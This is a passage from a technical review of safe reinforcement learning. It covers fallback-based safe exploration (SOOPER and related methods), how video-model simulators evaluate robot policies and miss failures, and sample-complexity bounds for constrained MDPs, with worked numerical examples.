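where γ is the discount factor again, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes action a and the fallback then does everything else. To make it pessimistic, Wendl and colleagues add a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step:

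Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (cₜ + λσₜ)]

The sum starts from the current state, and λ sets the weight on uncertainty. If Φ is below the budget d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over for the rest of the trial.

On the cart-pole rig, with a budget of 25 and no discounting, a trial might go like this:

| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Uncertainty penalty | Φ | In control |
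|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the track | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | Learner |
| Moving outward | 9 | 8 | 6 | 23 | Learner |
| Near the stop | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 | Fallback |

The fallback takes over safely at the third moment because of the check at the second moment. That check allowed the learner's action only because the fallback could be expected to finish with a total of at most 23 afterwards. Every permitted action therefore leaves the fallback enough budget to complete the trial, and the safety proof repeats this argument step by step.

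The trial also produces data about the region near the stop. If the data lower the last uncertainty penalty from 8 to 3, Φ falls to 21 and the learner may continue next time. The set of permitted behaviour therefore grows without the algorithm having to list it. The learner can also do things the fallback would avoid, as long as some of the budget is left.

### A simulated problem that ends early

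SOOPER trains the learner inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated trial ends if it reaches a point where the fallback would take over. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from there.

Suppose one plan earns 15 points before the fallback takes over, and the fallback would earn at least 40 more, so the plan is worth 55. A plan that earns 70 without triggering the fallback is better, so the learner is rewarded for staying within the budget. If no such plan exists, it can choose the plan worth 55. Because the safety limit is part of the simulated world, any standard reinforcement learning method can train the policy, without a Lagrange multiplier that oscillates around the limit.

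To encourage exploration, the learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This bonus works against the penalty, because uncertainty makes a state more attractive to the learner but also makes the fallback take over sooner.

When Wendl and colleagues didn't end the simulation early, the learner kept incurring high costs on the simulated cart-pole and race car tasks, because its training didn't account for the fallback interrupting it. With early endings, the learner relied on the fallback less and less.

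### What the two theorems promise

The first theorem is about safety. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. The second is about performance. With the same probability, the total regret over N episodes grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) √N

up to a constant factor, where Γ is the maximum information gain. If Γ stayed the same, four times as many episodes would double the total regret and halve the average per episode. In fact, Γ grows with the data, and the average shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy at the end, whereas this one also limits the reward lost along the way.

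Both theorems rest on the same assumptions:

- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a bell curve.
- The dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics fit the chosen kernel, and their norm is below a known limit.
- The fallback meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start. With high probability, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the best permissible policy, from any state.

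The model's plausible range must also contain the true dynamics throughout learning. Fiedler and colleagues criticise the third assumption in SafeOpt, so SOOPER has the same weakness. The last assumption is also demanding, because a fallback that drives well from the usual starting point may never have been trained to recover from the positions in which an exploring learner leaves it.

The safety theorem limits only expected cost, so a single trial can still go far over the budget, as with any CMDP constraint. Wendl and colleagues call limits on individual states an important next step.

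The uncertainty penalty in the proof can also be too large to use. Its weight is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ_noise

where n is the number of state variables, σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances and C is at least the highest cost of a single step. Take four state variables, γ = 0.99, β = 2, σ_noise = 0.1 and C = 1. The weight is then 5,940. Even if the model's uncertainty were only 0.001 at every step, the penalty would add up to 594 over a trial, although the true discounted cost can never exceed 100. With these numbers the fallback would take over immediately. In their practical tests, Wendl and colleagues tried several weights on the cart-pole task. Larger weights kept costs within the limit more reliably, and smaller ones allowed higher rewards.

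### Five simulated tasks and a race car

For the main simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback policy on a machine that differed from the one it later controlled. For example, the pole had a different length or the motors had a different strength. For the race car, the training simulator left out the interaction between tyres and ground. They then ran SOOPER and three other methods on five tasks, with five random seeds each. All methods started from the same fallback policy.

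SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. In further tests, it stayed within the budget on a cart-pole task using only camera images. It also did so when random disturbances of up to 0.25 changed actions that range from −1 to 1, which violates the theorem's assumption about noise.

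A good fallback also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared a trained fallback with a simple braking rule that stops the robot. Both kept the robot within the safety limit, but learning was slower with the braking rule. Learners whose own policy started from scratch did not master the task within 200 episodes.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the motors and the camera tracking system make this difficult. The fallback came from a simulator. Over five runs with different seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the fallback's reward, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fallback trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of real driving, and the average cost again stayed within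 budget.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the learning took place on a physical machine. But the car could touch a tyre and still stay within the budget. Each contact counts against the budget according to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle bump uses little of it. The published curves are averages over five runs, which can hide a single bad trial. A toy car can also usually drive again after hitting a tyre too hard.

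### Checking a policy against many sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, May 2026), which shares several authors with SOOPER, proposes a way to avoid the uncertainty penalty. The algorithm draws several complete models at random from the Gaussian process and requires a policy to meet the budget, minus a small margin, under every one of them. As data arrive, it trims each model to the range that is still plausible.

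Exploration is also a constraint, which requires the policy to pass through states whose total uncertainty is at least a set amount. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the trial sacrifices no reward. When no safe policy can meet the constraint any longer, the algorithm has little left to learn and stops exploring.

The proof needs enough samples for at least one of them to be close to the true machine. For M models of a machine with n state variables, the condition is

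M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With four state variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula demands at least 8,900 models even if φ is zero. If φ is 3, it demands about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues describe the bound as a worst case and used 30 models in their experiments with Gaussian processes.

With those 30 models, the algorithm stayed safe on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five seeds each, and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked policies only against the average model broke the safety limits on both tasks. These main experiments sampled each step separately because it was faster, but the theorem doesn't cover that method.

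Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on the race car, with three seeds and 75 episodes per run. They first collected 25,000 real steps with a safe but mediocre policy. The algorithm then improved on that policy and stayed within the cost budget of 15, which was deliberately set to allow light contact with the tyres. A version that used only average predictions had higher costs. In simulation, they trained five starting models per task on the same recorded data, then continued from each with five seeds, giving 25 runs per task. The method stayed safe on all five tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER.

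### A cheaper method for maps

Gaussian processes are slow with large datasets. Ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long to process, which is a serious problem for a planetary rover with a small computer. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents a method that needs much less computation and estimates how safe each square of a map is from a weighted average of nearby measurements. Each new measurement changes only the estimates for squares within a fixed distance, so an update takes the same time however much data the rover already has.

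The error of such an average has two parts. One part comes from random noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other comes from using neighbouring squares as evidence, and it can be as large as the Lipschitz constant times the width of the neighbourhood. In the experiments the constant was 0.08 and the width was 1, so an uncertainty of 0.08 remained however often the rover measured.

Before entering a square, the rover needs evidence that the square is safe, a safe route there and a safe route back, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's work. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a rover following this rule never enters an unsafe square. They don't need a limit on the norm, but they assume that the map has a finite number of squares, that the Lipschitz constant is known, and that every move has a known and certain result. The rover is therefore uncertain only about the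 terrain, which makes its problem much easier than the race car's.

They tested the method on a map of Martian terrain, counting slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations, compared with 10.73 seconds and one violation for an older method based on Gaussian processes. The paper also reports that the new method certified nearly three times as many safe squares, but its figure of 1,979 can't be right because the 40-by-40 map has only 1,600 squares.

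Reducing the computing time required more exploration steps, as Murali and colleagues acknowledge. That trade-off is worthwhile in a simulation, but on Mars each extra step also takes time and energy and wears down the wheels.

### How far neural networks depart from the proofs

None of the methods that handled camera images or the race car used a Gaussian process for the task. The race car's model takes 45 numbers as input because it needs several past measurements to make up for delays, and Gaussian processes work poorly with that many inputs. The researchers used ensembles of neural networks instead, and the proofs for Gaussian processes do not apply to them.

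The theorems hold only if the range contains the true dynamics for every state and action, at every stage of learning. An ensemble gives only the spread between a few networks, often five, trained on much the same data. Engineers can widen the spread until it matches the errors on recorded trials, but this tests it only where they have records, and safe exploration needs the range to be right in places the machine has never been. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural version "does not inherit the GP theorems".

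The practical versions also depart from the proofs by tuning the uncertainty penalty or the number of models experimentally instead of calculating them, and by solving the planning problem only approximately. In SOOPER's practical version, the networks must also learn the cost function, which the main proof treats as known.

SOOPER's switching rule holds up better under this change than the rest. It works with any model, as long as the estimate of the fallback's future cost is never too low and the fallback is safe. Engineers can test those two conditions more easily than they can check a large network's estimates for every possible policy. Dyna-SAuR, which trains its filter inside an ensemble, also depends on tests instead of a proof.

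Tests so far are encouraging. In Vignola and colleagues' simulated cart-pole task, an ensemble of five networks was enough to keep learning safe, and larger ensembles left a wider safety margin with slightly lower rewards. But safe runs on a handful of tasks support a much weaker claim than a theorem does. The methods with strong guarantees currently need constants that are hard to find, and those that scale to complex robots have no guarantee.

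### Cooling a data centre

Industry has managed without such guarantees, for example in Google's data centres. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) had an agent control the fans and water valves that cool a server floor. The agent first varied the controls at random within narrow limits for a few hours and fitted a simple linear model of temperature and airflow to the data. It then used that model to plan each action. It kept conditions on the floor safe and ran the cooling more efficiently than the existing controllers.

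The narrow limits, not the model's uncertainty, provided the protection during exploration. The limits worked partly because a server floor warms up slowly, which leaves time to correct a mistake, whereas there is almost no time to correct one when a cart is heading for a steel stop.

A larger system that DeepMind and Google described the same year did use uncertainty. Its neural networks predicted how each possible action would affect energy use and temperatures, and the system discarded actions whose predicted effects were too uncertain. The local control system then checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind reported energy savings of around 30%. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) reported savings of about 9% and 13% in later trials at two commercial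 buildings.

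## When does a surrogate approve a policy that then fails?

A surrogate usually approves a bad policy because the search favours policies that the surrogate overrates, because the policy reaches states missing from the data, or because small prediction errors grow over a long run. The main current evidence comes from robotics, where video models now stand in for real robots. Some of these models rank policies almost perfectly, but in the most detailed test of failure prediction, all seven models did poorly.

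### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose 50 cart-pole policies would all score exactly 300 on the real rig, and the surrogate's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 points. The engineer picks the policy with the highest prediction. The largest of 50 such errors averages about 2.25 standard deviations, so the chosen policy has a predicted score of about 390 and a real score of 300. This gap grows with the number of candidates. With 100, the largest error averages about 2.5 standard deviations, and the highest prediction is about 400.

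Screening still helps when the candidates really differ. If the real scores have a standard deviation of τ and the errors one of σ, the surrogate overrates the winner of 50 by about

2.25 σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With σ = 40 and τ = 80, this is 40 points, and the winner is about 161 points better than the average candidate. Screening is less useful late in a project, when the remaining candidates are about equally good and most of the predicted differences between them are errors.

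Errors can also be correlated, as when a surrogate assumes too little friction and may overrate every policy. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of 0.75, the error unique to each candidate has a standard deviation of 40 × √(1 − 0.75) = 20 points, so selection adds 45 points instead of 90. The shared error has a standard deviation of about 35 points. It doesn't affect which policy is selected, but it can make all 50 look safe when none of them is, and comparing the candidates won't reveal this error.

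An uncertainty penalty helps in two ways. If all the predictions are equally uncertain, subtracting 90 points from each leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the winner's forecast right on average. If some are more uncertain than others, the penalty can also change which policy is chosen. Without the penalty, a policy predicted to score 390 with a standard deviation of 60 beats one predicted to score 340 with a standard deviation of 10. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the scores to 270 and 320, so the policy with the less uncertain prediction wins.

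The penalty has to grow with the number of policies searched. For a single policy, subtracting 1.64 standard deviations gives a lower limit that holds 95% of the time. Among 50 policies, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls below its limit, and the search tends to select those policies. For all 50 limits to hold together 95% of the time, the penalty has to be 3.08 standard deviations.

### Where the records run out

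A surrogate's errors are usually largest where it has little data. A strong search tends to end up in these regions because they contain the most exaggerated predictions. For example, the evolved insulin policies recommended doses far above any in the patient's records. Better policies also tend to take actions that the old ones never took, and the records contain no evidence about those actions.

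*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two precautions from earlier research. One is to keep simulated runs short, which limits how far they can stray from real experience. The other is to train policies with conservative objectives, much like the pessimistic planning in the previous section.

Most recorded robot demonstrations are successful, so robot data contain few examples of failure. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, tested six existing video models on 100 ordinary recorded runs and 100 failed ones. They worked out the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the commands the model had received. All six models had larger errors on the failed runs. For the most accurate model, the error rose from 0.445 to 0.712. The researchers suggest that the models tend to generate videos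 that resemble successes even when the commands should lead to failure.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a model adds a new error e at every step, and the system multiplies whatever error already exists by a. After n steps the total error is

e (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1)

A balanced pole is unstable, so a is above 1. With a = 1.08 and an error of 0.01 degrees per step, the predicted tilt is wrong by 5.7 degrees after 50 steps and 12.5 degrees after 60. The episode ends at a tilt of 12 degrees, so by step 60 the prediction is too inaccurate to show whether the pole has fallen. If a controller keeps correcting the tilt and a is 0.9, the total error never exceeds 0.1 degrees. A model's accuracy over one step is therefore a poor guide to whether it can predict the outcome of a whole trial.

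Video models have an additional difficulty because they usually continue from real images during training, but from their own generated images in a long simulation. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models over 40 seconds. General-purpose models often started plausibly, but later the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Small errors could eventually change the verdict on a policy, and the models that made the best short clips were not always the best evaluators.

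Training a model on its own output reduces this problem. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated robot videos lasting 61 to 105 seconds. When they had trained the model only on short clips of its own output, image quality fell by 18.3 decibels between the beginning and end of the videos, which means the squared error per pixel grew roughly 68-fold. When they trained it on whole episodes and gave it a memory that kept the first image, a sample of older images and all the most recent ones, quality fell by only 6.0 decibels, or about a fourfold growth in squared error.

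### Ranking robots in generated video

A video simulator can replace the robot in a complete trial. It starts from the first camera images. The policy chooses each action based on the latest images, and the simulator generates the images that the cameras would show next, until the trial ends. A person or another model then scores the video.

In July 2026, *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues) tested eight policies this way. It took starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark of trials on real robots, and generated 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each. A vision-language model scored each run from 0 to 5. The policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on real robots, and the agreement improved as the number of runs increased. The whole comparison took about 100 hours on a single high-end GPU.

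The scoring credited a policy with the progress it made before the generated images broke down. This is a fair way to compare policies, but a run whose images break down can't show what the robot would have done next.

In October 2026, Tu and colleagues reported a similar result with a model trained to predict failures as well as successes. They selected six policies from the same benchmark and evaluated each in 90 sessions. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983. Their test was easier in one respect, because they gave the model each session's sequence of actions. The policy never had to respond to the generated images, so errors in those images could not affect its actions.

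Both results rest on few policies. Under standard statistical assumptions, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.94 to 0.998 for the eight policies and about 0.85 to 0.998 for the six. Even the lower ends are high, which is good evidence that these simulators can separate strong policies from weak ones.

### Why a good ranking can hide a dangerous policy

The correlation between predicted and real success rates is unaffected by an error that shifts or compresses all the predictions uniformly. Suppose three policies succeed in 10%, 50% and 90% of real trials, and a surrogate predicts 55%, 75% and 95%. The correlation is 1, but the surrogate overrates the weakest policy by 45 percentage points. An engineer who relies on the surrogate and requires a success rate of at least 50% would approve that policy.

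The correlation also depends on how much the tested policies differ. If a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected correlation is about 0.98. If the engineer has already discarded the weak policies and the remaining success rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to about 0.6, even though the surrogate is as accurate as before.

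Most importantly for safety, a success rate may not measure harm at all. In this invented example, the surrogate predicts success almost perfectly:

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real collisions per 100 trials | Predicted collisions per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 75% | 77% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 91% | 8 | 1 |

Policy C moves fast, so it usually finishes the task but sometimes hits something. It has the highest success rate in real trials, and the surrogate correctly ranks it first. With a limit of two collisions per 100 trials, the surrogate would also approve it, although the policy's real collision rate is four times the limit.

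A small error in predicted average success can also hide a dangerous weakness. A policy that works in 95% of scenes may fail every time a bottle is turned to an unusual angle. A surrogate that misses those failures overrates the policy's average success by only five percentage points.

### What WorldFailBench found

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether a video model reproduces the reasons for a policy's failures, the stage of the task at which they happen, and the scene changes that cause them. It covers two conventional robot simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and a real humanoid robot.

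The main results compare seven video models with RoboTwin, so they measure agreement with a simulator, not with a physical machine. Five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks 50 times each in RoboTwin, giving 5,000 reference trials. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same policies from the same starting scenes inside each video model. Two AI models judged whether the generated trials had succeeded, an expert settled disagreements, and human experts classified the failures. The team ran the RoboTwin trials twice to measure how much the results varied by chance.

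The benchmark separates planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. If 30% of a policy's reference trials end in execution failures but only 10% of its generated trials do, the error is 20 percentage points. The seven models' errors, averaged over both types of failure, ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points. Repeating the trials in RoboTwin gave an error of 6.1 points.

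Even when the surrogate correctly predicts that a policy will fail, it can mislead an engineer about what to fix. In one example, the real robot picked up a cloth and dropped it, while the generated robot tried to pick up the basket. Both trials failed, but the generated one would lead the engineer to work on the robot's choice of target instead of its grip.

**Stages of failure.** Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict which policies tend to fail at which stage. They practically could not, with correlations from −0.123 to 0.095. By comparison, the repeated RoboTwin trials had a correlation of 0.903. Even the model that best predicted overall success had a correlation of only 0.052 on stages, compared with 0.597 on overall success.

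One policy had to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, it failed while grasping the small block in 66% of trials and while placing a block in 16%. In one of the video models, these figures were 6% and 46%.

To test the video models at the boundaries between success and failure, the team changed the position, orientation or size of an object in small steps and looked for neighbouring settings where a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs and measured the success rates again with new random seeds. Each video model then had to predict which setting in each pair had the lower success rate, and by how much.

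The best model for each type of change identified the worse setting in 68.5% of cases for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. Repeating the trials in RoboTwin identified it in at least 95% of cases. Of the 420 predicted changes (seven models on 60 pairs), 400 (95.2%) were smaller than the actual change in RoboTwin.

In the most striking example, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

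The team deliberately chose pairs with large differences, so the 95.2% figure doesn't mean that video models understate 95% of all changes. A model that always predicted no change would have understated every difference in these pairs. The figure does show that these models were insensitive to the small changes in a scene that matter most for safety.

The benchmark included neither RoboWorld nor the model built by Tu and colleagues, so it also doesn't show that a simulator with near-perfect rankings misses failures. The best of its seven models predicted overall success much less accurately than either of those. Part of that difference is probably due to scoring, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the correlations from each task, while Jeon and colleagues combined many tasks, which lets errors on individual tasks cancel out. The next useful experiment would be to run the simulators that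 rank policies best through the three failure tests.

### Imagined successes and underrated experts

A surrogate's errors can depend on how good the policy is. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. The paper compares predicted and actual outcomes for four policies on three RoboTwin tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. On the line fitted to the comparison predictions, a real success rate of 10% corresponds to a predicted rate of about 18%, while a real rate of 90% corresponds to about 91%. These false successes therefore inflate the predicted success rates most for weak policies, which screening is supposed to remove.

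Davies and colleagues found the opposite error in a video model that they used for comparison with PrimeSim. They tested eight policies with success rates between 29.3% and 85.0% in the LIBERO simulator. The comparison model underrated the three best policies:

| Success rate in LIBERO | Predicted by the comparison model | Underrated by |
|---|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 12.0 points |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 12.7 points |
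| 85.0% | 66.7% | 18.3 points |

An engineer using this model would have ranked the best policy below the other two, although the model's overall correlation was 0.91. Underrating a policy is less dangerous than overrating one, but it can still do harm if it leads the engineer to reject the safest candidate and run another.

PrimeSim itself ranked all eight policies correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. Davies and colleagues then trained a policy for 200 steps entirely inside PrimeSim. The policy's predicted success rate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, while its rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%. This is encouraging because training also searches over policies and could have found ones that PrimeSim overrated, though a longer search would be a harder test.

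All of these comparisons use a conventional simulator as the reference, which can itself differ from reality. Davies and colleagues say it is still unknown whether PrimeSim is accurate enough to replace such a simulator when improving a policy for a physical robot.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Simulators differ from reality in lighting, textures, friction and the way objects behave on contact. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that measures the effect of these differences instead of trying to remove them all. The engineer runs the same policy in matching real and simulated conditions, then uses the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is

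average of the extra simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the matched pairs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 700 extra simulated runs, and the engineer also runs 60 matched pairs:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 40 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 11 |

The real success rate in the pairs is 42/60 = 70%, and the simulated rate is 47/60 = 78.3%. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 8.3 points, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 8.3 = 71.7%.

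The extra runs also make the estimate more precise. Under a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is 70% ± 11.6 points from the real trials alone and 71.7% ± 10.0 points with the simulator runs included. Matching that precision with real trials alone would take about 80 of them, so the simulator saves about 20. SureSim uses a stricter calculation that remains valid when there are few trials.

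Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm and a physics simulator, not a video model. With 60 matched pairs and 700 extra simulated runs, the interval for one policy averaged 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Across two policies, the method saved only 20–25% of the real trials, but the interval is valid even when the simulator is biased.

The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.59 when the object could start in any of four positions. When the researchers removed the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulated results had reflected the hardest position's greater difficulty, but not the smaller differences between the other three.

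The guarantee holds only if the engineer picks the real test conditions at random from the full range the estimate is meant to cover. It also applies only to one policy chosen in advance. If the engineer calculates intervals for 50 policies and reports only the best, that selection again makes the result too optimistic.

Extra simulated runs help little with rare accidents. If neither the robot nor the simulator has a collision in 60 matched pairs, the real collision rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at the 95% confidence level. A million more simulated runs without a collision would not lower that limit, because the simulator might not model what causes real collisions. The 60 real trials also need a safeguard, such as a safety filter or a fallback policy.

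### Penalising disagreement between simulators

An engineer can also test a policy in several simulators that differ in friction, weight or motor delay. As with ActSafe's plausible models, disagreement between the simulators is a warning even when the average predicted cost is low.

SPiDR, an algorithm published in 2025, applies this idea during training. It randomly varies the simulator's physical properties and raises the predicted safety cost where the resulting versions give different outcomes. Its developers reported that it kept two kinds of physical robot safe in tests, despite the gap between simulation and reality.

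Disagreement between simulators reveals only the errors they don't share. In the bottle example from WorldFailBench, the seven video models disagreed about whether turning the bottle would help or hurt, which would have been a useful warning. But the largest fall any of them predicted was 20 points, and the actual fall in RoboTwin was 100, so an engineer who relied on the worst prediction would still have been far too confident.

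### Training a surrogate on failures

When the training data lacks failures, the most direct remedy is to add some. ESP does this by alternating between the surrogate and the real task, but each new failure has to happen on the real task. Tu and colleagues instead altered the commands in successful recordings, for example by making the gripper reopen after it had grasped an object.

The researchers had no videos of what these altered commands would have done, so they had the model generate several possible videos and scored each one on whether the robot followed the commands and whether the result was physically plausible. They needed both scores because rewarding only plausibility tended to produce scenes in which almost nothing moved or the motion contradicted the commands, while rewarding only following the commands made objects behave less realistically.

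The final model was about equally accurate on successful and failed runs. Most of the improvement came from earlier training on recordings of robots and human hands, which cut the error in the robot's actions from 1.108 to 0.355. Training on altered commands reduced it further to 0.332, so it is unclear how much that training contributed to the correlation of 0.983.

Li and colleagues used a similar method with more human judgement. People marked defects in thousands of generated videos, and a scoring model learned from their labels. Training the simulator against this scoring model reduced the share of videos with an implausible interaction from 48% to 6%, according to human reviewers. Predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.1 points, versus 12.9 for the comparison predictions. Li and colleagues warn that the method scores only what the cameras show, so it can reward a video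 that looks right but is physically wrong.

Automatic judges can also be unreliable. Ma and colleagues had a general-purpose vision-language model rate how realistically robots and objects interacted in generated videos. Its ratings had a slight negative correlation (−0.11) with how well the videos matched real outcomes. A judge they trained on human scores did much better and gave the same score as people for 87.8% of videos.

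Even a perfect judge of plausibility could not always tell whether a predicted outcome is correct. When a gripper closes on the edge of a wet bottle, the grip might hold or slip, and a video of either outcome would look realistic. The engineer needs measurements from real bottles to learn how often the grip slips.

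## Does safety cost extra trials or save them?

Safety adds trials in some ways and saves them in others. Caution adds trials because the learner has to gather data to show that a better policy is safe. Models and filters save trials by reusing old data and keeping the learner out of regions where it would learn nothing useful. Theorems describe the number of extra trials fairly precisely, at least for small problems. The evidence for savings comes from experiments, mostly in simulation, and the savings depend on how much the engineer already knows about the machine.

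### The price of a strict budget

A learner can aim for a policy that may slightly exceed the cost budget or for one that never does. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data each aim requires. Their learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. With S states and A actions, the number of samples grows as

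slight excess allowed: S·A·log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)³e²)

no excess allowed: S·A·log(1/δ) / ((1 − γ)⁵e²ζ²)

apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. Here e is how much reward the policy may lose compared with the best one and, in the first formula, also how far its cost may exceed the budget. The guarantee may fail with a probability proportional to δ. The *Slater constant* ζ is the budget minus the expected cost of the safest possible policy, so it measures how much room the budget leaves.

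With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost of a trial lies between 0 and 100. If the budget is 25 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 5, then ζ is 20 and the strict version needs 25 times as many samples as the other. For 100 states, 4 actions and e = 1, the formulas give 10 billion samples for the strict version and 400 million for the other, leaving out constants and logarithms. If even the safest policy has an expected cost of 24, then ζ is 1 and the strict version needs 10,000 times as many.

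The learner needs the extra samples to keep a safety margin. It plans with estimated probabilities, so a policy that appears to cost exactly 25 might really cost 25.3. The algorithm therefore plans for a slightly smaller budget, reduced by more than the estimation error. But a smaller budget lowers the reward. One way to cut the expected cost by 0.2 is to run the safest policy, which costs 20 less, in 1% of trials. Each of those trials may give up as much as 100 points of reward, so the average loss could reach 1 point, the most that e allows. The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within about 0.2 instead of 1, and five times the precision takes 25 times the data.

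Vaswani and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better than the strict bound in the worst case. If slight violations of the constraint are allowed, the problem needs about as much data as it would with no constraint.

The gap remains when the learner has no simulator and must run whole episodes of H steps. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, the learner then needs on the order of S·A·H³/e² episodes if it may slightly exceed the safety limit and S·A·H⁵/(e²ζ²) if it may not. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on 1/(e²ζ²) for tasks judged by their long-run average reward.

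All these guarantees cover only the policy the learner returns at the end. The learner may go over budget many times while gathering the data.

### Staying within budget from the first episode

A learner that may never exceed the cost budget, even during training, needs a safe way to begin. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives it a fallback policy with a known expected cost c₀ below the budget d. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, raises the estimated cost of rarely tried actions (pessimism) and raises their estimated reward (optimism) so that they remain worth exploring. It then runs the policy with the highest adjusted reward among those whose adjusted cost is within the budget.

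At first, the data are so scarce that even the fallback's adjusted cost may exceed the budget. The algorithm therefore runs only the fallback until that cost has fallen well below the budget. Policies close to the fallback are then allowed, and the learner can start to improve.

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable model that fits the data, while keeping its cost estimates pessimistic enough to stay within the true budget. In the table, K is the number of episodes and g = d − c₀ is the gap between the budget d and the fallback's cost c₀. The numerical rows use a small task from the DOPE experiments, with S = 3, A = 2, H = 6, a budget of 3 and a fallback cost of 0.6. Rewards are scaled to at most 1 per step, and all entries omit constants and logarithms.

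| | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret for large K | (H³/g)·√(S³AK) | (H³/g)·S·√(AK) |
| Bound on episodes with only the fallback | H⁴S³A / min(g, g²) | H⁴S²A / g² |
| Fallback-only episodes in the small task | 29,160 | 4,050 |
| Average regret per episode after a million episodes | 0.66 | 0.38 |

These numbers illustrate how the bounds grow and are not forecasts. Even so, 4,050 episodes is a long time to repeat a policy the engineer already has, in a task with only three states. The wait is longer when the fallback's cost is closer to the budget. If that cost were 1.8 instead of 0.6, DOPE's figure would rise to 16,200. Wendl and colleagues proved a similar square-root bound for SOOPER, which handles machines with continuous states.

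Both algorithms stay within the expected-cost budget in every episode with high probability. Liu and colleagues also studied a learner that knows what cost a safe policy can achieve but doesn't have such a policy. It has to exceed the budget in some early episodes, but its total excess stays below a fixed amount however long it runs, and its regret grows at the same rate. Having a fallback policy therefore prevents those early violations without changing how fast regret grows.

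Experiments by Bura and colleagues, averaged over 20 runs per task, show that how quickly a safe learner improves depends heavily on the algorithm. OptPess-LP was so pessimistic about costs that it kept choosing the fallback for long stretches, and its regret rose in an almost straight line. DOPE started from the same fallback but began to improve much sooner, and neither algorithm exceeded the budget. On a task about streaming media over a wireless link, the algorithm that learned fastest was one that is allowed to exceed the budget during training, and it did so by a large amount. Staying within the budget slowed learning on that task, but a better algorithm recovered much of the lost time.

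### Rare disasters and the 3/n rule

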